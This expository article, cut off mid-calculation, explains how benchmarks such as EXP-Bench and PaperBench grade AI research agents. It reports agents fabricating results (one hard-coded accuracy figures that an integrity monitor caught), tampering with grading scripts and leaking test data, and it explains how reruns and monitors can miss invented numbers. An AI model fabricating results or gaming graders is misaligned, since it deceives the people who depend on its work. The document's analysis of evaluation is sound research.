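# Text-only and executable ground truth in evaluating AI research agents

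## What counts as a correct answer on a research task

An AI research agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out some or all of the steps of a scientific study. The model decides what to do next, and the surrounding software lets it read files, search the literature, and write and run code. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists agents' usual tasks as searching papers, formulating proposals, running experiments, and writing and reviewing manuscripts. Some systems attempt the whole sequence. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran for 228 hours without a break and produced 100 papers.

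Researchers use benchmarks to compare these agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the agent's work. Benchmarks differ in how much they give the agent to start with. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a research question from a published AI paper, a short description of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the paper itself, and the agent has to write all of the code. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the least of the three, little more than a question and some datasets, and the agent has to design the experiment.

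To judge an agent's work, a benchmark needs a ground truth, which is the result it treats as correct. Research is harder to grade than an exam with an answer key because the agent returns a mixture of code, numbers and prose, any of which can look right and be wrong. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, and a fluent manuscript can hide unsupported claims. New findings also have no answer key, and checking one may take laboratory work or a large human study. Benchmark builders therefore often take a finding from a published study and ask the agent to reach it again.

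"Correct" can mean several things. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between code that runs, outputs that are correct, analysis decisions that an expert could defend, and an improvement in measured performance. An agent can do well by one of these standards and poorly by another. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-driven scientific tasks, one configuration of Claude wrote programs that ran in 92.2% of cases but solved the task in only 32.4%, counting the best of three attempts.

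### One finding, as a sentence and as a script

Data augmentation adds altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped ones, to a model's training data. Suppose a paper on image recognition reports that removing it lowers accuracy, the percentage of test images the model labels correctly, by about 3 points. A benchmark builder turns this result into a task by giving an agent the model and the images and asking it to find out how much augmentation matters.

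The builder can keep the sentence as text-only ground truth, a standard of correctness that exists only as a written description of the expected method, result or conclusion. A person or a language model reads the agent's conclusion and decides whether it matches. If the agent writes that accuracy fell from 91.0% to 88.1%, the decision is easy. If it writes that augmentation "helps somewhat", it gives the right direction but not the size. If it reports a drop of 1.6 points, the grader has to decide whether that counts as "about 3". The conclusion alone also doesn't prove that the agent trained anything, since a model that has read many papers on augmentation might guess the answer.

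The alternative is executable ground truth, a standard that the builders establish or apply by running code. Here they write a script that trains the model with and without augmentation and records the difference. Training involves chance, so they run it three times and get drops of 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2 points. Now they need a tolerance. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, use a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 19 times out of 20. For *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula is

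*m* ± *t* · *s* · √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *t* comes from Student's distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With *m* = 3.0, *s* = 0.2, *n* = 3 and *t* = 4.30, the interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.0. A reported drop of 2.4 passes, 1.6 fails, and nobody has to interpret the word "about". The interval is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of the noise. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow it to roughly 2.5 to 3.5, and the agent with 2.4 would fail. So the script does not remove judgement altogether: the builders exercised it beforehand, when they chose the number of runs and the width of the interval.

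### Validating a task and grading the work

"Establish or apply" in that definition covers two separate steps, which people often conflate when discussing benchmarks. Validating a task means checking, before any agent attempts it, that the task is solvable and its ground truth is correct. Grading means deciding whether an agent's work meets the ground truth. Benchmark builders can run code for either step, both or neither.

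The augmentation task shows why this matters. If the builders run their script three times to get the reference answer but grade only the number each agent reports, an agent that invents "2.9 points" passes. They might instead copy "about 3 points" from the paper unchecked and rerun every agent's code on a clean machine. If the paper's figure came from a bug, agents that do the experiment properly will fail. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They call a task valid if agents can solve it exactly when they have the ability being tested, and an outcome check valid if a positive result indicates success.

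Each of the four combinations has a well-known example. In SWE-bench, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), the agent repairs reported faults in real software. In CORE-Bench, it reruns the code of published papers and answers questions about the output. The other two examples are the full version of PaperBench and a cheaper version, Code-Dev.

| | Grading runs the agent's code | Grading does not run the agent's code |
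|---|---|---|
| Builders ran code to validate the ground truth | SWE-bench: the builders ran the tests before and after the known repair, and grading runs them on the agent's repair | CORE-Bench: the builders reproduced each set of results three times, and grading compares the agent's reported values with theirs |
| Builders validated the ground truth by reading and expert review | PaperBench: the builders wrote the criteria with the papers' authors, and grading reruns the agent's code on a fresh machine | PaperBench Code-Dev: the criteria about code come from the same rubrics, and a language model only reads the agent's source code |

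Full PaperBench fits its cell imperfectly because its check is half executable and half textual. The rerun produces logs and output files, and a language model then reads them to decide whether each criterion holds. Only the Code-Dev cell is text-only throughout. FIRE-Bench also belongs in that cell, although its agents run many experiments, because its ground truth is the prose and caption around a figure or table in a published paper. Wang and colleagues compare the agent's written conclusion with that text.

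### The forms a check can take

Some executable checks compare the agent's answer with a reproduced number, as in the augmentation example. Others, such as those in SWE-bench, use software tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. A third kind sets a measured score to beat, which requires no known finding. In the augmentation example, instead of checking for the 3 points, the builders would ask the agent for any training method that pushes accuracy above 91%.

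Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym*, a benchmark of this kind, from five papers that earned distinctions at leading AI conferences in 2025. For each paper, they kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison, and removed the paper's proposed method. The agent gets this repository, a description of the goal, a grading script it can call as it works, and a budget of time and money. The best older method sets the score to beat, and the paper's published result serves as a soft upper bound. To validate the set-up, they put each missing method back and reproduced the published scores with small deviations.

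An agent based on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs. The task in that run was to explain the predictions of time-series models, scored on two variants of a metric. On one variant, the agent reached 0.589, against 0.448 for the best older method and 0.463 for the paper's own method. On the other, its best score was 0.525, below the older method's 0.573. Whether the agent beat the paper therefore depends on how the benchmark combines the two scores.

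A low score also doesn't show whether the agent had a bad idea or implemented a good one badly. To separate the two, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a hint describing the core idea of the removed method. With the hint, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones. The older method reached 86.8%, which suggests that the agent's weakness was implementation. The researchers also had a second agent inspect the logs and file changes after each run, because an agent can raise its score by tampering with the grading script or copying test data into the training data.

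Text checks range from reading by an expert to reading by a language model, called an LLM judge. Expert reading is slow. Starace and colleagues found that grading a single attempt to replicate a paper can take a person tens of hours. A rubric, which is a list or tree of written criteria that the work meets or fails one by one, makes the reading more uniform for both people and models.

FIRE-Bench uses an LLM judge to grade an agent's findings. One of its tasks asks how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy follows a U-shape, highest when the information comes at the start or the end and lowest when it comes in the middle. A language model splits both this answer and the agent's conclusion into single claims, and a judge decides which of the agent's claims follow from the published ones. The agent's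 score combines the share of its claims that match published ones and the share of published claims that it recovered. Wang and colleagues had people check a third of the reference cases and found that the automatic procedure had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86.

Both families are widely used. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) classifies 24 agent benchmarks, including itself, by their main scoring method. Ten use tests, a task metric or a check of the answer, and five use a rubric. The other nine mix methods or vary them by task.

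### False passes and false fails

Any of these checks can err in two directions. A false pass is a wrong result that the grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct result that it rejects. Sensitivity is the share of correct work that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect work that it fails. (Recall is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of passes that the work deserved.)

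*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, offers a clean set of figures, though its task is much simpler than research. People checked an LLM judge's verdicts against official answers. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the results are:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 612 | 9 (false passes) |
| Judge fails | 108 (false fails) | 271 |

The judge accepted 612 of the 720 correct answers, a sensitivity of 85%, and rejected 271 of the 280 incorrect ones, a specificity of 97%. It tended to reject answers that were accurate but short on detail. As a result, the system appears to get 62.1% of questions right when the true figure is 72.0%.

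The size of this distortion follows from the two rates. If θ is the true share of correct work, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity, the expected raw score is

*q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7. The formula then becomes 0.3 + 0.6θ, so an agent that gets everything wrong still scores 30%, and a real gain from 40% to 50% appears as a gain from 54% to 60%. Some runs can't be scored this way because they end without a gradable answer. *Grading the Grader* (2026), a paper on a data-analysis system, records these runs separately from wrong answers, which is sensible because agents often stall.

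Executable checks make the same two kinds of error. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some requests are impossible by design and doing nothing counts as the correct response. In KernelBench, which evaluates low-level code for graphics processors, tests that used too narrow a range of inputs inflated the success rate by 31 percentage points. But a flawed test passes the same work every time, and someone who reads it can find and fix the flaw, whereas an LLM judge may reach different verdicts on the same work on different days.

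Text standards are especially prone to false fails, because an agent may reach a sound conclusion that is not in the original paper. Wang and colleagues looked for such conclusions among the claims that their judge had left unmatched. Most of these claims contradicted the published finding or were irrelevant to the question. Plausible alternatives made up 4.5% of unmatched claims for the weakest agent and 10.9% for the strongest. These shares are small, and a plausible claim may still be false, but the strongest agent's higher share suggests that the problem will grow as agents improve.

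### Cost, coverage and strength

Choosing between text-only and executable ground truth involves three trade-offs, the most visible of which is the work of validation. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers, cut them to 90 with automatic filters and ended with five, each of which needed a cleaned repository, a grading script and a trial with the missing method restored. Copying a finding out of a paper takes almost no work by comparison, but writing a careful standard can take much longer. Each PaperBench rubric, with its accompanying notes, took many tens of hours.

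Text-only ground truth can cover more kinds of research than executable ground truth. An expert can write down what a good answer would contain for nearly any task, but no script can decide whether a literature review is fair or a hypothesis is worth testing. ResearchGym filtered out theory, surveys, papers without public code or data, and experiments that needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which left only a narrow range of research.

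The remaining consideration is how much a pass proves. If a grader reruns the agent's augmentation experiment and measures a drop of 3 points, the code works and the number is real, but the experiment may still be unsound. An agent that removed augmentation and also shortened the training might get the same 3-point drop by accident. Someone reading the code would notice the shorter training, but checking only that the result is within tolerance would miss it. However, Starace and colleagues concluded that it is infeasible in practice to fully establish that code is correct without running it, so the full PaperBench has separate criteria for the source code, its execution and the results.

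## EXP-Bench: executed and text-only tasks in one benchmark

EXP-Bench contains both executable and text-only ground truth. Kon and colleagues ran the original scripts for some of its 461 tasks before testing any agent, but for others they had only a written account of the question, the method and the answer. They use the same grading procedure for every task, in which a language model reads the agent's work and, for part of that work, a program also runs the agent's code.

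### From 51 papers to 461 tasks

The papers come from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024. Kon and colleagues kept papers with public code and favoured those with many citations and many GitHub stars and forks. Widely used code is more likely to work, so these papers are probably easier to reproduce than the average one.

OpenAI's o3-mini then turned each paper into tasks, each with a research question, an outline of the method and an expected outcome. Papers tend to scatter the details of an experiment across the main text, tables and appendices, so the model made several passes. It searched the whole paper for the main findings, then went through the evaluation sections one at a time, sorting them into background and possible research questions. A final search picked up settings it had missed.

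Next, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent in the paper's repository, looked for a chain of scripts that would carry out the experiment. It had both the question and the expected outcome, so it was looking for code to fit a known answer. The pipeline ran each candidate chain, and if the run failed, the agent revised the chain or tried another. Once a chain worked, the agent traced through the code and wrote out its steps in plain language. The grader judges a tested agent's implementation against these written steps, so the ground truth is text even where running code established it.

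In one published example, the agent must test whether HEAL, a system that lets vehicles pool what their sensors detect, still detects objects well when the vehicles' reported positions are slightly wrong. The expected outcome is that HEAL keeps its state-of-the-art accuracy, with no figure given. The ground truth also includes seven experimental variables and 14 steps, from reading the command line to saving the accuracy at each noise level. The agent's instructions already specify the four noise levels and the three accuracy measures, so the agent has little left to design. The benchmark has 12,737 separately graded items like these, about 28 per task.

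### Validation with and without a script

When a task has a matching chain of scripts, the pipeline runs them in a clean container, an isolated software environment with nothing left over from earlier work, and compares the output with the paper's result. A mismatch sends the task back for another attempt. Kon and colleagues don't say how close the match had to be or how many times they ran each script, so there is no equivalent of CORE-Bench's prediction interval. They also don't explain how they handled very large experiments. One of the 51 papers, on attacks that get around language models' safeguards, needed about 55,000 GPU hours. If its tasks were checked this way, the scripts presumably covered only part of the original work.

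When a task had no matching scripts, people checked by hand that the extracted research objective agreed with the paper. Comparing a task with its paper can catch extraction errors, including two kinds that Kon and colleagues found while developing the pipeline. Some questions gave away the answer, such as one asking whether a method could achieve "around 34.64% lower" computing cost, and some expected outcomes did not match the paper's findings.

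The manual check can't detect an error in the paper itself, such as a published figure that came from a bug. It also can't establish that the released code produces the result, that the data are still available, or that the experiment fits the agent's hardware and time limit. A careful reader might suspect any of these problems but would have to run something to find out.

Running the original scripts also doesn't show that an agent could rebuild the missing script from the instructions. One early error was an instruction to set "appropriate" model parameters, with no values given. The original script contains the values, so it would run and match the paper, but an agent that chose other reasonable values might get a different result and fail. To find this kind of fault, someone has to attempt the task with only the materials the agent receives.

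Kon and colleagues don't disclose how many of the 461 tasks have executed ground truth and how many have text-only ground truth. An appendix divides each paper's tasks among columns headed T1, T2 and T3 but doesn't define the headings. The split matters for interpreting a low score, because failure on a task whose scripts ran and matched the paper is probably the agent's fault, while a text-only task may have been impossible. Ten impossible tasks would hardly affect the results, but 200 would limit even a perfect agent to 57%. If the split were published, anyone could compare agents' scores on the two groups, and a large gap would be a reason to inspect the text-only tasks.

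Faulty ground truth would matter even more if developers trained agents on these tasks, because it would teach the agents to produce wrong results. Kon and colleagues propose such training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check rewards correct work. In a survey of earlier experiments, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists EXP-Bench among automatically verifiable tasks. The label fits the grading, which needs no human, but it could give readers the impression that someone had run the code behind every answer.

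Manual validation at first took about two hours per paper. With the finished pipeline, it took about 20 minutes, plus roughly $60 in language-model fees. At nine tasks per paper, 20 minutes allows just over two minutes per task, which is enough to compare a task with its source but not to investigate whether the experiment works.

### Grading the agent's work

Each agent worked in a fresh container with four GPUs and a limit of 40 minutes per task. Grading starts with an integrity monitor, a language model that checks the log of the agent's actions for three violations: opening the paper, using version-control commands to reach other versions of the code, and presenting invented or copied data as experimental results.

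The HEAL task shows why the monitor is useful. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an evaluation script structured much like the original, but in a separate file it hard-coded accuracy results, which the monitor flagged as fabricated. Such behaviour was common among agents of the time. *MLR-Bench*, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases.

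An LLM judge, also o3-mini by default in the evaluation code Kon and colleagues released, then gives three scores. The design score is the percentage of experimental variables the agent got right. For implementation, the judge counts how many of the written steps appear in the agent's code changes. It marks the conclusion as correct or incorrect. The original scripts are a guide to what a correct implementation might look like, but the agent's code doesn't have to match them line by line.

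Kon and colleagues report no comparison of this judge with human graders, so its sensitivity and specificity on these tasks are unknown. Their examples suggest that written criteria could produce errors in both directions. Their description of the HEAL task names two independent variables, position noise and rotation noise. The ground truth lists four, adding the shape of the noise distribution and the method of combining sensor data. An agent that gave the same description would miss two of the seven expected variables, even if its experiment were sound.

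A speech-recognition example shows the opposite error. The agent has to build a network that recognises "yes" and "no" with a word error rate below 1%. Kon and colleagues write that an agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro built the network correctly. But the code they print beside this claim has one simple layer, marked as a placeholder, where the reference network has three convolutional layers and an output layer. The placeholder expects 40 input values, while the task specifies 23, so the program would probably crash at that layer.

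The last part of grading would catch a crash like that. A program runs the agent's code in a new container and checks whether it executes and produces the expected outputs. Because these runs take a long time, Kon and colleagues executed only part of the work. The share varied widely, with 420 tasks run for one agent and 56 for another. An agent with a sound experiment could also fail this check because of a missing library. Problems with the software environment accounted for 29% of the recorded execution failures.

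### The scores from 2025

Kon and colleagues tested five language models in two agent programs, OpenHands and IterativeAgent. These are the results for four of the seven combinations, in percent except for the number of tasks executed:

| Agent and model | Tasks executed | Code runs | Design | Implementation | Conclusion | Design, implementation and conclusion all correct | All correct and code runs |
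|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 420 | 15.0 | 18.4 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 235 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 237 | 9.3 | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 111 | 25.2 | 6.4 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best scores for design and implementation were between 20 and 35%, but at most 0.5% of executed tasks passed every check. Kon and colleagues kept the 0.5% figure when they published the work at ICLR in 2026. Newer models have overtaken the ones in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, though they are still informative about the grading.

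On the strictest measure, the best agent's score of 0.5% on 420 tasks is two successes, and the runner-up's 0.4% on 235 tasks is one, so only one success separates them. No other combination completed a task successfully.

Kon and colleagues also showed how scores on the executed tasks fell as they added conditions. The run counts in the last column are estimates that assume their averages pool all 1,414 executed runs. The estimate for the last row agrees with the three successes in the main results.

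| Conditions | Average score | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the integrity monitor | 20.6% | 291 |
| Design and conclusion also correct | 3.7% | 52 |
| Implementation also correct | 0.4% | 6 |
| Code also runs | 0.2% | 3 |

The final halving comes from only about three runs. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the conditions. Execution came last, after the written criteria had already eliminated almost all the runs. If it had come first, it would have removed most of the runs, since only 15% of the o3-mini agent's executed work passed.

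The 20.6% figure is puzzling because Kon and colleagues say that, before the execution stage, they discarded runs that failed the monitor. Every executed run should therefore have passed the monitor, giving a score of 100% in the first row. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents cheated.

There is another oddity in the results for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. On these tasks, the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.0% when design, implementation and conclusion all had to be correct, but 3.0% when the code also had to run. Adding a condition can't increase the number of successes, so the two percentages almost certainly have different denominators. The scores are consistent with one success in 51 graded tasks (2.0%) and one in 33 executed tasks (3.0%).

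Other scores in the same row fit this explanation. The conclusion score of 17.6% matches 9 of 51, and the execution score of 27.3% matches 9 of 33. Kon and colleagues state neither denominator, and their text mentions 36 tasks in this category, so the reconstruction isn't certain. Still, the possible difference in denominators is a reason not to compare scores that include execution directly with those that don't. Nothing indicates that the researchers chose the executed tasks at random, so those tasks may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

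### Why the benchmark combines its checks

Kon and colleagues found that the conclusion and execution scores each varied a lot when taken alone, for different reasons. An agent can write a plausible conclusion without doing an experiment. In the HEAL task, for example, a model could guess from the question that the system works as its designers intended, which is the expected answer. OpenHands agents often gave plausible answers without running anything and still earned high partial scores. Execution alone is a weak test because mock code can run. A script that prints invented accuracy figures will usually finish without an error.

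EXP-Bench uses a conjunctive score, which counts a task only if it passes several checks at once. It pairs the conclusion with the design, so that a correct answer doesn't count without a valid plan, and the implementation with execution, so that code must be both appropriate and runnable. The second pairing makes a large difference. Of the o3-mini agent's executed tasks, 15.0% had code that ran, but only 2.9% had code that also implemented the right experiment. The judge found that about four in five of the working programs implemented the wrong experiment or only part of the right one. For the agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 33.2% and 14.9%, so more than half of its working programs fell short.

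Kon and colleagues also argue that conjunctive scores are more reliable because they vary less. This is less convincing, since part of the reduction is arithmetic. If a share *p* of tasks passes, the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail results is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The spread is 0.36 at a pass rate of 15.0% and 0.17 at 2.9%. It falls by about half because fewer tasks pass, and would do so even if the combined check were no more accurate. The evidence from mock code and unsupported conclusions is a better reason to combine the checks.

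Requiring work to pass every check also makes correct work more likely to fail. If four checks each passed 90% of correct work, and their errors were independent, only 66% of correct work would pass all four. The results on causality, a category of about nine tasks, may include some failures of this kind. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced appropriate, working code on 66.7% of the executed causality tasks and reached the right conclusion on 44.4%, but none of its work passed every check. Its average design score was 36.6%. The agent may have planned these experiments badly, or it may have planned them well but described the variables differently from the ground truth. Someone would have to reread the designs alongside the code to find out.

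## PaperBench: the same papers scored with and without running the code

EXP-Bench's scores with and without execution may cover different sets of tasks. PaperBench, by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, allows a closer comparison because it scores the same 20 papers both with the agent's code executed and, in the Code-Dev variant, with a language model only reading the code. The team also checked the language model's verdicts against those of human experts.

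### The replication task

The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the papers for talks or highlighted presentations in 2024. An agent receives one paper and an addendum in which its authors clarify points that the text leaves open. It must write all the code for the experiments, plus a script called reproduce.sh that runs them and regenerates the results. Obtaining a paper's results by writing new code is replication from scratch, whereas reproduction means running the authors' own code on their data. Replicating one of these papers would take a human expert at least several days.

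Agents may browse the web but may not open the authors' repository or anyone else's replication of the paper. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden URLs, reviewed the matches by hand and set 10 scores to zero.

The papers are not a random sample of AI research. PaperBench excluded theory, experiments that needed several machines, work that depended on closed models such as GPT-4, and studies that collected new data from people. The team then asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed. Highlighted papers with cooperative authors and modest hardware needs are probably easier to replicate than most.

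### From pass-or-fail criteria to one score

Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is the broadest outcome, that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced. The branches divide this into smaller outcomes, and each leaf is a single criterion that a submission passes or fails. PaperBench kept dividing outcomes until an expert who knew the paper could check a leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, and the agents never see the rubrics.

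Every item in the tree has a weight relative to its neighbours. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score of child *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. Here is a small tree for the data augmentation example, with invented weights and grades:

| Branch and its weight | Criterion | Type | Weight within branch | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
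| Method, 2 | The code trains the image model as the paper describes | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Method, 2 | The code can switch augmentation off | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment, 3 | The code measures the accuracy of both models | Code | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment, 3 | The script trained both models and recorded their accuracy | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| Experiment, 3 | Recorded accuracy falls by about 3 points without augmentation | Result match | 2 | Fail |

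The method branch scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.5. The root combines them as (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.70, so the submission scores 70%. If the script had crashed before training either model, the execution criterion would also fail, but the submission would still score 55% without completing an experiment.

A paper's number of leaves doesn't affect its share of the final score, which is a plain average over the papers. One paper, on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of the total, but it counts for 5%, the same as a paper with 69 leaves. The rubric weights are a matter of judgement, and Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

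Writing the rubrics took longer than any other part of building the benchmark, at several weeks per paper. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often more than once. The team tried using models such as o1 to write the rubrics, but they couldn't produce a reliable one from start to finish, though they summarised papers well.

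This validation was careful but consisted of reading. The builders did not run a complete solution to confirm that it earned full marks, and the authors' own code would not have served as one because it was often incomplete or buggy. Nobody therefore knows the highest score a perfect agent could reach, although the authors' involvement makes a badly wrong criterion less likely.

### Three types of criterion

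Code development criteria cover whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. Execution criteria cover whether a particular step ran when the script was executed, and result match criteria cover whether the output agrees with the paper. One of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget after further training. Its rubric includes a code criterion for generating and scoring predictions on a specific test set, an execution criterion for running one forecasting method in every listed configuration, and a result criterion that removing one component of the method lowers its average score.

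PaperBench has 3,674 code criteria, 4,076 execution criteria and 566 result criteria. In principle, a rubric could contain only result criteria, because matching a paper's results would be enough to replicate it. Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give partial credit to agents that do a lot of useful work but don't match the results.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini in the main experiments, decides each criterion separately. It always receives the paper, but the files it gets from the submission depend on the type:

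| File | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| The reproduce.sh script | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files produced by the rerun | No | No | Yes |

The log and output files come from a rerun after the agent finishes. The benchmark copies the submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU and runs reproduce.sh there. For result criteria, the judge considers only data files that this rerun created or changed, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a file of invented accuracy figures in its folder. The clean machine also exposes submissions that depend on software the agent installed by hand but left out of the script.

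The rerun can't completely rule out fabrication. A program that prints made-up numbers will print them again on the new machine, and the judge does not receive the source code when it grades a result criterion. The judge could still notice the fabrication when grading the code and execution criteria, so the three types of criteria partly compensate for one another's weaknesses.

Submissions without a reproduce.sh score zero on every execution and result criterion. PaperBench allowed the scripts up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average. Few of the papers' experiments could finish in that time, so most scripts probably crashed or attempted only a small part of the work.

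### Code-Dev and its savings

PaperBench Code-Dev skips the rerun and grades only the code criteria. In the augmentation tree, the submission would score 100% on Code-Dev whether its score on the full benchmark was 70% or a crash had lowered it to 55%.

Code-Dev's main advantage is its lower cost. These are 2025 prices with o1 as the agent and o3-mini as the judge. The Code-Dev figure for the agent's run is based on Starace and colleagues' expectation that agents need only half the time when they don't have to run experiments.

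| | Full PaperBench | Code-Dev |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run on one paper | $400 | $200 |
| Grading one paper | $66 | $10 |
| One run on all 20 papers, with grading | $9,320 | $4,200 |
| GPU needed | Yes | No |

Skipping execution makes grading about 85% cheaper but the whole evaluation only about 55% cheaper, because the agent's run costs more than the grading. The table leaves out GPU rental, which would widen the gap between the two versions. Expert graders would cost far more than either version, at around $1,200 per paper for 12 hours' work.

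Collapsing the lower branches of a rubric, so that the judge gives one score to a whole group of criteria, may cut grading costs without dropping execution. When Starace and colleagues tried this on one submission, grading cost a tenth as much and the score barely changed. At about $7 per paper, this method would cost less than Code-Dev grading. However, they published the result for that submission only and saw the method perform poorly in other cases.

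Even Code-Dev can be expensive for small research groups. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used five of Code-Dev's papers, citing the cost and the large variation between runs, and kept the best of three attempts. It tested whether agents replicate papers better when given code snippets from related work. A model extracted and rewrote the snippets. Only 52% of them ran at first, so the model debugged them until they all did. With the snippets, one agent's Code-Dev score rose from 42.3% to 53.2%. But Code-Dev doesn't run the finished repositories, so the higher score doesn't show whether working snippets led to working replications. The paper's abstract describes the gain as an improvement on "PaperBench" without mentioning Code-Dev.

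*ReproAgent* (2026), which presents a more recent agent for turning papers into code, covers all 20 papers but also uses Code-Dev. It notes that the rubrics test whether a repository implements a paper's specific methods, not only whether it runs. This is an advantage over checking only that the code runs, since EXP-Bench showed that working programs can still be wrong. But full PaperBench has the same advantage because it keeps all the code criteria.

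### Code that agents wrote but could not run

Starace and colleagues tested models in two agent programs. BasicAgent lets the model use tools until it decides that it has finished. Most models stopped early, so the team also built IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and tells the model to take one small step at a time. The limit was 12 hours unless stated otherwise. The table gives average scores in percent, by type of criterion:

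| Agent or group | Code | Execution | Result match | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 26.0 |
| Human researchers, best of 3 attempts, 3 papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

These scores are from early 2025 and are out of date, but they still show how much a score can depend on the choice of criteria. The o1 agent with IterativeAgent met 43.3% of the code criteria by weight, 4.5% of the execution criteria and none of the result criteria. On a separate Code-Dev evaluation it scored 43.4%, almost the same as its code score on the full benchmark. Code-Dev thus seems to measure the code component faithfully, but its score does not show that the code hardly ever produced a result.

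The full score of 24.4% also obscures this, because nearly all of it came from the code criteria. If the weight of each type of criterion didn't vary between papers, the code criteria would need a little over half of the total weight to produce that score, and would have supplied at least nine-tenths of the agent's marks. The full score therefore doesn't mean that the agent replicated about a quarter of each paper, and the separate result match score is more informative.

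A code-only score can also rank agents differently from an execution score. With BasicAgent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than o1 on code (35.4% against 19.5%) but lower on execution (1.8% against 5.7%). The standard errors on the execution scores are under one point, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On these figures, Claude is the better choice for drafting code that a person will finish, but there is some reason to prefer o1 if the experiments need to run.

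Preventing o1 from stopping early more than doubled its code score but did not improve its execution score. With the time limit extended from 12 to 36 hours, the code score stayed level, but the execution score rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and a few results matched for the first time. The execution gain is small enough to be noise, but if it was real, Code-Dev would not have shown it.

The human researchers held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning, but their best attempts met only 8.9% of the result criteria after 48 hours of work. The zeros are therefore partly due to the time limit and the size of the papers, not just to weaknesses specific to AI agents.

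### Predicting the full score from Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a noisy preliminary indication of how an agent would do on the full benchmark. For o1, the two scores had a correlation of *r* = 0.48, and the best-fitting line, with scores written as fractions, was

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05.

With o1's average Code-Dev score of 0.434, the line gives 0.245, close to the actual 0.244. A fitted line normally passes through the averages of the data used to fit it, so this agreement doesn't show that the line predicts well. Predicting the score on a particular paper is harder.

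For that purpose, a correlation of 0.48 is weak. Its square, 0.23, is the share of the variation in full scores that the line accounts for. The typical size of the remaining error, as a fraction of the original spread, is

√(1 − *r*²) = √(1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.88.

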